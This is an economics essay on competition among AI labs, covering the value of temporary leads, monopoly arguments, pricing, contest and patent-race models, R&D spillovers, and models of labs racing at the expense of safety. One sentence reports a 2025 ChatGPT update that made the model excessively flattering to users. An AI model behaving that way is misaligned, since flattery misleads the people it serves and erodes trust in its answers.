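Nobody knows in advance when a rival will catch up. If a rival is equally likely to catch up at any moment, with a probability of about *h* a month, the expected value of the lead is π/(*r* + *h*). For a lead that lasts 12 months on average, *h* is about 8.3%, so the risk of being copied reduces the lead's value as much as an interest rate of 8.3% a month would. At π = $1 billion, the lead is worth $10.7 billion.

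The formulas assume that the extra profit stops when a rival catches up, but some customers may stay with the leader out of habit. The lab that lost $6 billion on a 3-month lead would recover the whole loss, ignoring interest, if the customers who stayed brought in $300 million a month for another 20 months.

The extra profit from being first can be tiny from the start. Korinek and Vipra calculated from a November 2024 public ranking that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Few customers will pay much more for an advantage they can hardly notice. Many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compared this with Bertrand competition, in which companies selling identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit.

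### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A leader can charge more if it has few competitors. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. If *C* is the cost of supplying a quantity *Q*, then *C*(*Q*) is less than *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂) for any way of splitting *Q* between two companies that supply *Q*₁ and *Q*₂.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI is tending towards this kind of concentration. Training costs keep most companies out. The first successful product also collects data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman expect many fields to support only one or a few models. They doubt that open-weight models will change this, partly because anyone running one at large scale may have to rely on the dominant cloud companies.

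Goldstein and Salib argue that training a model costs too little to keep competitors out. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of serving OpenAI's users at around $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion.

This doesn't quite refute the idea of a natural monopoly, because a single company would still be cheaper. It would spend $6 billion to train a model and serve everyone, while two companies would spend $7 billion between them. Goldstein and Salib reply that a second producer may be just as cheap once the first has reached capacity, as with factories that make ping-pong balls. That is true of data centres, but a trained model has no capacity limit, because anyone with the weights can run as many copies as they have chips for. Their better argument is that the extra $1 billion is small compared with the revenue available, so a second company can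 afford it, and having a choice may be worth more than that to customers.

Goldstein and Salib also expect followers to keep any monopoly short. If training costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion will cost $500 million to match eight months later and $125 million after two years. They compare this to a nineteenth-century railway whose competitors saw the price of laying the same track halve every eight months. The last improvements in performance are also the most expensive, so a follower can save a lot of money by offering a slightly worse model.

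Costs at the frontier, by contrast, have been rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for the most advanced models has roughly tripled every year. When the cost of competing grows faster than the market, fewer companies can survive. Suppose AI labs together earn $30 billion a year after running costs, and each has to spend $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six labs. If that cost triples each year while the market doubles, there will be room for four labs after one year, two after two years and one after three. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or the market will grow faster.

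These two arguments are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the market. A few labs could dominate the frontier while dozens sell models that are six months behind. The followers would still limit what the leaders could charge, since customers could settle for an older model.

The dispute over user data is harder to settle. Goldstein and Salib think user data now matters little, because labs improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems with answers a computer can check. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. But Goldstein and Salib accept that it could become important again for practical work, such as an electrician's, that a model can't easily practise in a simulation. A lab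 whose agents already do such work for thousands of companies would then have data from it that a newcomer couldn't buy.

Recursive self-improvement, which Korinek and Vipra also discuss, would most strengthen the case for monopoly, because the follower would be copying a model that the leader had already replaced with a much better one.

So far, the market for models has been more open than Narechania and Sitaraman expected. They wrote before DeepSeek released R1, and Sitaraman later acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that a small Chinese company had matched or beaten the American giants with far fewer resources. The pair's concerns about chips and cloud computing have held up better.

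Goldstein and Salib think the present arrangement may be close to ideal. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, to argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit. A temporary lead rewards the lab that achieved it, and followers then force that lab to innovate again. This works only if the reward covers the cost of the research, and Goldstein and Salib don't show that it does.

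### Prices, customers and profits

If frontier models were already commodities, the best ones would sell for little more than they cost to run, and customers would readily switch to cheaper suppliers. Older capabilities do become cheap quickly. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-4 models by 92% while improving them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

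Goldstein and Salib give the example of o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, and its more capable successor GPT-5, which cost $1.25. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the fall took four months, not the roughly eight they report. OpenAI had already cut o3's price to $2 in June.

Falling prices don't prove that competition has removed the profit, because the cost of running models has fallen too. Even a monopolist would usually pass on some of the saving to attract more customers.

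The premium customers pay for the best models is more informative. At the end of 2025, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek charged $0.42 for V3.2, about a sixtieth as much. In research that MIT Sloan reported in January 2026, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models cost about 87% less to run than closed ones and performed about 90% as well when released, yet accounted for only about 20% of usage.

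Paying that much more can make sense when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a leading model costs $5 per programming task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a follower costs $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure takes $100 of an engineer's time to fix, the expected cost is $15 with the leader and $20.50 with the follower. For sorting emails, where a failure might cost a few cents, the follower is the obvious choice. A lead is therefore worth most in difficult work, and copying may remove the profit from easy tasks years before it removes the profit from hard ones.

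Customers also seem to switch suppliers less often than the number of competing models would suggest. In July 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, published a survey of companies that build products with language models. Over the previous year 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and only 11% had changed supplier. But Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of this market had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%. Customers' reluctance to switch may protect a lab's existing sales for a while, but it doesn't help the lab win new customers in a fast-growing market.

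Lab revenue has grown despite the copies. OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025, and by March 2026 its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was above $25 billion. Anthropic had reported an annualised $14 billion in February and was narrowing the gap.

Profit is harder to assess, because a lab pays to develop its next model while still selling the last one. In a simplified example Dario Amodei gave in a 2025 interview, a lab spends $100 million on a model that brings in $200 million the following year, but that year it also spends $1 billion on the next model. The lab reports a loss of $800 million even though its first model earned twice what it cost. If copying halved each model's revenue, every model would only break even, and the lab could never recover its growing losses.

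In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated whether GPT-5 had paid for itself. From August 2025 until a newer model replaced GPT-5 in December, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about half of it on running its models. The remaining $3 billion or so was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. This comparison slightly understates GPT-5's return, because some of that research will also benefit later models. But it also overstates the return, because many people would have kept paying for ChatGPT even if GPT-5 had been no better than its competitors.

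Anthropic had two profitable quarters by September 2026, which shows that a leading lab can make money even with followers only months behind. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but keep only 1% of it as profit, about the margin of an American grocery store. A business that spends half its revenue on running its models is still far from a margin that thin. But labs' margins could fall that low if customers stopped caring about the difference between the best model and the next best.

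The clearest profits have gone to a supplier, Nvidia. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most labs use. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it made a net profit of about $32 billion on revenue of $57 billion. That 56% margin is stronger evidence that Nvidia can overcharge than its market share is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI's supply chain, points out that a company may have a large share simply because it has the best product. Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take some of Nvidia's business, so its lead may not last either, but it has lasted much longer than any lab's.

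### How leaders protect their returns

Most companies don't rely mainly on patents to protect what they invent. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how well different methods worked. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average scores for new products were 5.6 for sales and service, 5.4 for lead time, 4.3 for patents and 3.6 for secrecy. Lead time was one of the best protections, even in industries where everybody expected imitation.

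AI labs rely on secrecy more than those executives did. But secrecy makes a lab less attractive to researchers who want credit for their work, and it leads labs to repeat one another's failed experiments. Levin and colleagues warn that strong protection can slow progress when each advance builds on earlier ones. They doubt that the semiconductor industry could have moved as fast as it did in the 1950s and 1960s if the law had protected every invention strongly.

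Restricting access gives imitators less to learn from but reduces sales. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $1 billion a month by selling a model to everyone, but followers would match it after four months. The lab would earn an extra $4 billion. If it sold only to selected partners and earned an extra $400 million a month, its lead would have to last ten months to bring in the same amount. If a competitor independently discovered the same methods and released its own model after five months, the lab would earn only $2 billion.

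A lab can also keep its best model for its own use, which was Arrow's last resort for an inventor who couldn't sell safely. Its researchers can use the model to build the next one, but the lab gives up revenue and uses chips that could have served customers. It also faces the problem Arrow noticed, because it knows less about designing drugs or running a bank than the companies that would have bought the model.

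Building products around a model is usually a better way to keep customers. A follower may match the model within months, but it doesn't have the customer's files, contracts or trained staff. Google and Microsoft have put AI into their email and office software. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Is market power in AI inevitable?* that even an inferior AI can be hard to displace when it is part of a platform with strong network effects. But building products requires extra staff, and a lab may end up competing with its own customers. A software company that buys a lab's model has good reason to look for another supplier when the lab starts selling a rival product.

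Computing capacity protects a leader even after others have its methods, because a follower with an equally good model can't serve customers without enough chips. It is also the most expensive protection, and a lab that rents its servers leaves much of the profit to the cloud company and the chipmaker. Capacity stays scarce only until competitors finish building their own, which gives each of them a reason to build more and sooner.

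## Why competitors can spend too much in total

A data centre can be a good investment for the lab that builds it even when labs are spending too much in total. Labs build partly to keep up with one another, so they can all spend more without any of them getting ahead. Whether that is over-investment depends on whose costs and benefits you include.

A firm over-invests if it spends more than would maximise its own expected profit, given what its rivals are doing. An industry over-invests if its firms spend more than would maximise their combined profit. Whether the spending is too high for society also depends on the gains and losses to everyone else, such as customers and accident victims.

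Suppose two labs each spend $2 billion a year on advertising. Either would lose $3 billion of profit if it stopped while the other continued, so both are right to advertise. But if the advertisements only move customers between them, the labs would together be $4 billion better off if both stopped. They spend too much in total, even though neither spends too much given what the other spends. The spending also wastes society's money unless the advertisements tell customers something useful.

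If the labs spent the same $4 billion on making their models faster, their market shares might not change, and the industry would still be spending too much. But if customers valued the extra speed at $10 billion, society would be $6 billion better off. A single firm can also invest more than is profitable for it and benefit everyone else, like the company in the previous section that wrongly expected a lasting monopoly.

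The labs' spending can also overstate the cost to society. When labs outbid one another for the same chips and researchers, part of the money becomes extra income for Nvidia's shareholders and the researchers, which is a transfer and uses up no resources. The electricity and the engineers' time are costs to society because they can no longer be used for something else.

A loss doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. A project that costs $10 billion and has a 30% chance of earning $50 billion brings in $15 billion on average. A company that can afford the risk should go ahead, although it will lose its money seven times out of ten. A company can also make a foolish bet and win. The decision should be judged by what the company could have known at the time.

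### A contest for one prize

Economists call a competition a contest if every participant pays its own costs, whether or not it wins. In the simplest model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, a contest works like a lottery in which every dollar spent buys one ticket. If lab *i* spends *xᵢ* and all the labs together spend *X*, its chance of winning a prize worth *V* is *xᵢ*/*X*, and its expected profit is:

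*V* × *xᵢ*/*X* − *xᵢ*

An extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by (*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*². The lab should keep spending until that improvement is worth exactly the dollar it costs:

*V*(*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*² = 1

If there are *n* identical labs, each spends the same amount *x*, so *X* = *nx*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

- spending by each lab: *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²
- spending by all the labs: *X* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

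This is an equilibrium, meaning no lab can do better by changing only its own spending. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for a prize of $100 billion.

| Number of labs | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **3** | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| **5** | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| **10** | 9 | 90 | 1 |

With five labs, the winner gains $84 billion and the other four lose $16 billion each, even though all five made the best decision available to them. Four failed labs would therefore not show that anyone had miscalculated. The industry's total profit is better evidence of whether labs miscalculated, because five well-informed labs should make $20 billion between them. However, an unforeseeable fall in demand might also make the industry lose money overall.

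The five labs would be better off if they all spent less. If each spent $8 billion, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise from $4 billion to $12 billion. But any one of them could then raise its chance to 43% by spending about $25 billion, for an expected profit of $19 billion. Without an agreement they can enforce, the labs will go back to spending $16 billion each.

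Total spending depends on how strongly money affects the outcome. In the basic model, a lab that doubles its spending doubles its odds against each rival. If doubling its spending raised those odds by only about 41%, five labs would spend $40 billion in total instead of $80 billion.

### When the highest spender always wins

An all-pay auction is a contest without luck in which everyone pays and whoever spends the most wins the prize. If a rival knew that a lab would spend $40 billion, the rival could win by spending $41 billion, so each lab has to keep its spending unpredictable.

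With two labs and a $100 billion prize, each lab is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and $100 billion. A lab that spends $30 billion wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings equal its costs. The same is true of any other amount in that range. Since neither lab makes a profit on average, together they spend an average of $100 billion. Five labs would also spend an average of $100 billion in total, or $20 billion each. But in a single auction, two labs might happen to spend $80 billion and $90 billion, a total of $170 billion for a prize worth $100 billion.

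AI development has been closer to the lottery than the auction, because a large budget improves a lab's chances of building the best model but doesn't guarantee it, as OpenAI showed by overtaking Google. The auction would be a better description if all customers switched at once to whichever model scored highest.

### Patent races

In both of these models, the prize would exist even if the competitors spent almost nothing. The models therefore describe lobbying for a government contract well but research poorly, because research creates the prize the labs are competing for. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a patent race in which spending makes an invention arrive sooner. Each firm pays for a research programme at the start, which gives it some chance of success at every moment afterwards, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize.

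As more firms join the race, each spends less, but the first success comes sooner on average. Loury found that firms still spend too much in total. Each one spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores the damage to its rivals' chances, and too many firms join.

A hypothetical lab has a 5% chance each month of making a discovery worth $10 billion. The research costs $3 billion, and the interest rate is 1% a month. Working alone, the lab would succeed after 20 months on average, and the discovery's expected present value would be $8.3 billion. If an identical lab joined, the average wait would fall to 10 months and the expected present value would rise to $9.1 billion.

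The newcomer spends $3 billion but adds only about $0.8 billion of value. Joining still looks profitable because it has an even chance of winning, so it expects to receive $4.5 billion. Most of that money would otherwise have gone to the first lab. Together the two labs are $2.2 billion worse off than a single lab would have been.

The newcomer could still be good for society, because Loury's analysis leaves out any benefit that the winner can't collect. If the discovery were worth $100 billion to society as a whole, having it ten months earlier would be worth about $7.6 billion, and the newcomer's $3 billion would be well spent. The question also matters for current spending. *The AI investment race*, the Bank for International Settlements' calibrated model of AI investment, cites Loury's paper.

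### Why copying should make firms spend less

All of these models make it harder to argue that copying leads to over-investment. Copying makes the prize smaller, and labs spend less on a smaller prize, so easy copying would reduce excessive spending. If copying cuts the prize from $100 billion to $30 billion, five well-informed labs will spend $4.8 billion each, or $24 billion in total.

Economists have usually worried that it is too strong a remedy. As Arrow argued in 1962, firms that can't keep the benefits of their inventions will invest too little in making them. Whether that happens in practice depends on two effects of one firm's research on others:

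- Technology spillovers help other firms, which learn from the research without paying its full cost.
- Business stealing hurts other firms, which lose customers to the improved product.

Large spillovers point to under-investment because the firm ignores benefits that go to others, but business stealing points to over-investment because the firm counts the sales it takes from rivals as part of its own reward. In the patent race example, the newcomer took $3.8 billion from the first lab and added only $0.8 billion.

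The two effects are hard to measure separately because rivals often use similar technology. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close American companies were in technology, based on the fields they patented in, and in the market, based on the industries they sold in. A company's research should help companies that share its technology but not its customers, and hurt those that share its customers but not its technology.

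Companies also do more research when times are good, which could make research look more productive than it is. To avoid this bias, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. They found both effects, but spillovers were much larger. Research and development returned at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it.

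Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. By their rough estimate, an extra $100 of research returned $58 a year to society and $14 to the company. They found substantial under-investment, but acknowledge that companies might have been investing too much, in what they call an "arms race", if business stealing had been the larger effect.

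This is strong evidence against assuming that competitive research is wasteful, but weaker evidence about AI today. The estimates are averages over many industries, and they measure the effect of adding a little research to what companies were already doing. They can't show whether the next $100 billion would do as much good when a few companies are pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Much AI spending also goes to data centres that serve customers, and rivals learn far less from these than from research.

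### A mistake that everyone shares

Copying can still lead to over-investment if firms don't expect it. Suppose five labs each believe the prize is worth $100 billion, when copying will reduce it to $30 billion. Together they spend $80 billion and lose $50 billion. If they had expected the copying, they would have spent $24 billion and made $6 billion. The gap between a $100 billion prize and a $30 billion one is roughly the gap between a permanent lead and a three-year lead in the previous section's figures.

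One lab still wins the $30 billion prize after spending $16 billion, so it makes $14 billion even though its decision was based on a serious mistake. Anyone who studied only the winner would conclude that its judgement was excellent.

The more labs compete, the less they can overestimate the prize before they lose money as a group. A group of *n* labs breaks even if it overestimates the prize by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). Two labs lose money if they believe the prize is more than twice its true value, five if they overestimate it by more than 25%, and ten if they overestimate it by more than 11%.

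The size of the loss also depends on how many labs make the mistake. If only one lab believes the prize is worth $100 billion, and the other four know its true value and can predict what the mistaken lab will do, that lab spends about $20 billion and the others cut back to about $2 billion each. The total is $28 billion, only $4 billion more than if all five had been right. The mistaken lab even has a small expected profit, because the others have cut back.

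The $50 billion loss in this model requires a belief that most of the industry shares, so one overconfident chief executive isn't enough to cause it. This gives some support to critics of race framing, because a shared description of the competition could mislead every lab in the same direction, and their errors would add up.

But there is little evidence that the labs share this belief. Executives may instead be spending to remain among a few survivors, as Amodei seems to be. If so, they may not be mistaken about copying.

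### What customers gain when investors lose

If competition from copies forced prices down, customers may have saved all of the $70 billion that the labs expected and didn't receive. The labs would then be $50 billion worse off and their customers $70 billion better off, so the spending would still have left society $20 billion better off overall.

That doesn't make $80 billion the right amount for society. If the labs had spent $24 billion and produced the same technology, society would have gained $76 billion. The other $56 billion was worth spending only if it produced at least that much value by improving the technology or bringing it forward. In a pure lottery contest, it would have achieved nothing. In a patent race, it would have brought the technology somewhat sooner, and the benefit would depend on how much people gained from having it earlier.

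To show that the spending in a boom wasn't excessive, its defenders would need to compare the results with what a smaller sum would have produced. Those who point to the useful things a boom left behind often miss that these show only that the spending was better than none.

### Overspending in experiments

We have so far assumed that labs that know the size of the prize spend the amount that is best for them. People in experiments usually spend more than that. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests in which participants knew what the prize was worth. In one of the earliest, from 1989, pairs of participants competed for $8. In equilibrium, each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

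Participants overspent in 28 of the 30 studies. The median rate of overspending was 72%, and in those 28 studies it ranged from 10% to 256%. In several of them, the average participant lost money.

Overspending tends to rise with the number of competitors. One experiment in the review compared groups of two, four and nine. The last two columns of the table show total spending as a share of the prize.

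| Players | Overspending | Equilibrium total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| **4** | 61% | 75% | 121% |
| **9** | 230% | 89% | 293% |

Together, nine people spent almost three times the value of the prize they were competing for. Even in the most wasteful equilibrium of an all-pay auction, total spending only equals the value of the prize on average.

Some of this overspending is confusion. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, and the equilibrium was to spend 22.5 each. Players with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Choosing amounts at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20, respectively. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) describes later work on the same 30 studies, which found that overspending rises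 with budget size up to a point and then falls.

Many people also like winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero and told participants they would have to pay whatever they spent, more than 40% of them still spent something. Those participants also tended to spend more when the prize was real.

Overspending is easy to miss because it costs the overspender little. In the contest between five labs, a lab that spends $20 billion instead of $16 billion reduces its own expected profit by only $0.2 billion, but it reduces the other four labs' combined expected profit by $3.8 billion. Even a board that knew the true odds would see almost nothing wrong with the decision.

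Adding 72% to the figure for five AI labs would be a mistake because the participants were playing an unfamiliar game for small sums, usually with money the experimenters had given them. They spent less when they had to earn the money first. Executives have analysts and far more at stake. But labs that spend their investors' money are in a somewhat similar position to participants who were given money, and executives can't repeat a $16 billion decision thirty times to learn from their mistakes.

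People also overspent less when they divided the prize in proportion to what each had spent, although the equilibrium was the same as when one player took it all. AI companies share a market more than they compete for a single prize. If talk of a race makes executives think that one company will take the whole market, they might overspend more. The experiments don't test this, because they changed the actual rules and not just the description.

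Participants did much better when they could talk to each other, because pairs who communicated usually agreed to spend almost nothing. A similar agreement between companies could be illegal, and it could be bad for society if the spending would have produced something useful. Sheremeta notes that in research races, unlike most contests, society may benefit from the extra effort.

### Speed at the expense of safety

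An industry can spend too much on one thing and too little on another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

In this model, dividing the same total resources among more firms makes each firm devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This can happen without any increase in the industry's total spending, so tracking that total would not reveal the shift toward speed.

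Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms expect to gain from AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. A simple example, with numbers that are not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever causes it. Each firm has an equal chance of being first.

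| Number of firms | Expected share of the prize | Expected cost of catastrophe | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| **2** | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| **3** | 23.3 | 30 | −6.7 |
| **5** | 14 | 30 | −16 |

With five firms, all would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one dropped out and the others carried on with the same risk, it would still face the $30 billion expected cost and give up its chance of the prize. It would lose less by racing, $16 billion on average, so it races. Wioletta Dziuda gave the same reason in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), arguing that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

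This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also means they may sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that their calls for such rules may be partly self-interested, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because there is enough for both capabilities and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm could also help by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too.

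Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by one of the same researchers, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. A government that wanted to merge labs for safety would need evidence about which model is closer to reality. It would also have to weigh the higher prices customers might pay with fewer suppliers.

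Copying could change these results considerably. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The result applies to races in which the winner gets a large prize and later finishers get little. If followers can copy the winner within months, they have much less to lose by waiting.

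*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. In the extreme case where every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all three would slow to the 69-month pace even without the rule. In practice, copying takes time and labs keep secrets, so copying would slow them less. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

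Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of competition so that labs devote half their computing power to research. He therefore assumes a fast race and works out how much competition would explain it, which isn't evidence that competition is that strong.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Each lab would therefore gain as much from hurrying as before, although the audits might still reduce the danger.

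Labs may not need a formal limit if they can see what their rivals are doing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. When the danger is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does. Both stop by a definite point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but they may continue until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

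Better monitoring doesn't always help. When two firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster monitoring can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes safe only when monitoring is faster still.

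## Whether current AI investment is excessive

Contest theory explains how AI companies could spend too much in total, but not whether they do. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that AI investment is around 1.5 times the socially efficient level. The estimate rises to around three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy less extra when prices fall.

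If the lower ratio applied to the $755 billion that the five big American spenders are forecast to spend this year, about $250 billion would be excessive, or about $500 billion at the higher ratio.

### A contest for a few dominant positions

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, companies compete over time for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the revenue. Those that commit money early gain a head start. They pay partly with debt and partly through circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's parameter values on company accounts and disclosed deals.

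Business stealing causes the over-investment, and an example with invented numbers shows why elasticity matters. Five companies own ten data centres each, and the industry takes in $600 billion, or $12 billion per data centre. One company can build an eleventh for $10 billion. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, assuming that revenue is still split equally among all data centres.

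| | More elastic demand | Less elastic demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry revenue with 51 data centres** | 609 | 603 |
| **Extra revenue for the builder** | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| **Revenue lost by rivals** | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| **Industry's gain after paying for the building** | −1 | −7 |

The company profits from building in either case, so it builds. But when demand is less elastic, it takes most of its new revenue from its rivals, and the industry loses seven times as much.

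Rungcharoenkitkul also models what happens if revenue disappoints. AI hardware has few other uses, so companies that need to sell it to repay their lenders would all be selling into the same weak market. Losses therefore grow with debt, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely. One company's failure can spread to others through their shareholdings and purchase commitments, especially if the network is concentrated.

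The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a version of this model to compare a future in which AI earns all the revenue that companies expect with one in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing fails. The sector's surplus shrinks as companies commit more, and in the bad case it can turn negative.

The BIS defines this surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service. This measure leaves out what customers gain beyond what they pay, so a shrinking surplus shows over-investment for the industry but not necessarily for society. The working paper makes the larger claim that investment exceeds the socially efficient level. How far that is true depends heavily on how much customers gain from the extra capacity, which is hard to measure while prices and products are changing quickly.

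### How copying affects the estimate

Copying by followers reduces the incentive to over-invest only if it eliminates the leader's profit. If the profit passes to another lab, labs still have a reason to compete for it. A model in which a few winners take most of the revenue could therefore still apply to AI, even though it seems a poor fit for a technology that followers can copy within months.

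In the earlier example, a lead that brought in an extra $1 billion a month was worth $100 billion if it was permanent, but only $3 billion if it lasted three months. If a different lab takes the lead every three months, the leads are still worth $100 billion together. The labs might spend as much in total as they would have on one permanent lead, but spread over many years. If followers instead match the leader and compete prices down, customers receive the $1 billion a month. Labs that expected this would spend much less.

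In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models almost instantly. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other labs took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of the loss. On this marketplace, first place mostly passes from lab to lab, and the contest continues.

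A version's share can fall without its revenue falling much. OpenRouter grew so fast that the typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start. How fast share falls depends on the task. In programming, a frontier version's share of usage halved in nine weeks, but in role-play it took seven months, and in translation there was no decline. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they probably switch more slowly.

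Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little in improving their models, the opposite of Rungcharoenkitkul's conclusion. Better models benefit customers by more than the price they pay, but they also take sales from rivals. Zhang and colleagues calculate that rivals lose $75 for every $100 of benefit customers get beyond what they pay. A lab that considers only its own profit therefore overlooks a net benefit of $25 to everyone else.

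This calculation holds rivals' behaviour fixed. In a contest, rivals would respond to a better AI model by spending more, as they do in Rungcharoenkitkul's economic model. The calculation also covers only model development, while most AI investment goes to data centres and chips. Both papers could therefore be right if labs do too little research while cloud companies build too many data centres.

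Copying could make companies spend more. Stanford Econ Review (2026) suggests that cheap competitors such as DeepSeek reduce the reward for innovation but may also push companies to race harder to stay in the leading group. The fear of falling behind makes more sense for data centres, where catching up can take years, than for models. The expectation of copying should therefore reduce excessive spending on training models but have much less effect on data centre construction, where most of the money goes.

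### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter approach the question from the other direction and ask what companies would have to believe to justify their spending. Their answer, that productivity in the AI sector will rise about 2.7-fold, comes from a short calculation:

1. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion. If this only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of their equipment wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
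2. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity becomes *m* times as high, companies want *m* times as much equipment.
3. Over four years, they have to replace one year's wear on the old equipment, buy the additional equipment, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock. In billions of dollars, this costs 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*).
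4. Actual and projected spending for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7.

The result changes only moderately with how long the equipment lasts. The same formula gives 2.3 if the equipment lasts six years instead of four, and 3.0 if it lasts three.

The calculation assumes that the last dollar each company spends breaks even, so any over-investment would inflate its estimate of the boom that companies expected. For example, if a third of the spending were excessive, as the BIS's lower ratio implies, a 1.9-fold rise in productivity would be enough to justify the rest.

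Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers can be too optimistic as a group, and that companies in a race may invest in the expectation of market shares that add up to more than the whole market. To address the second problem, they repeat the calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

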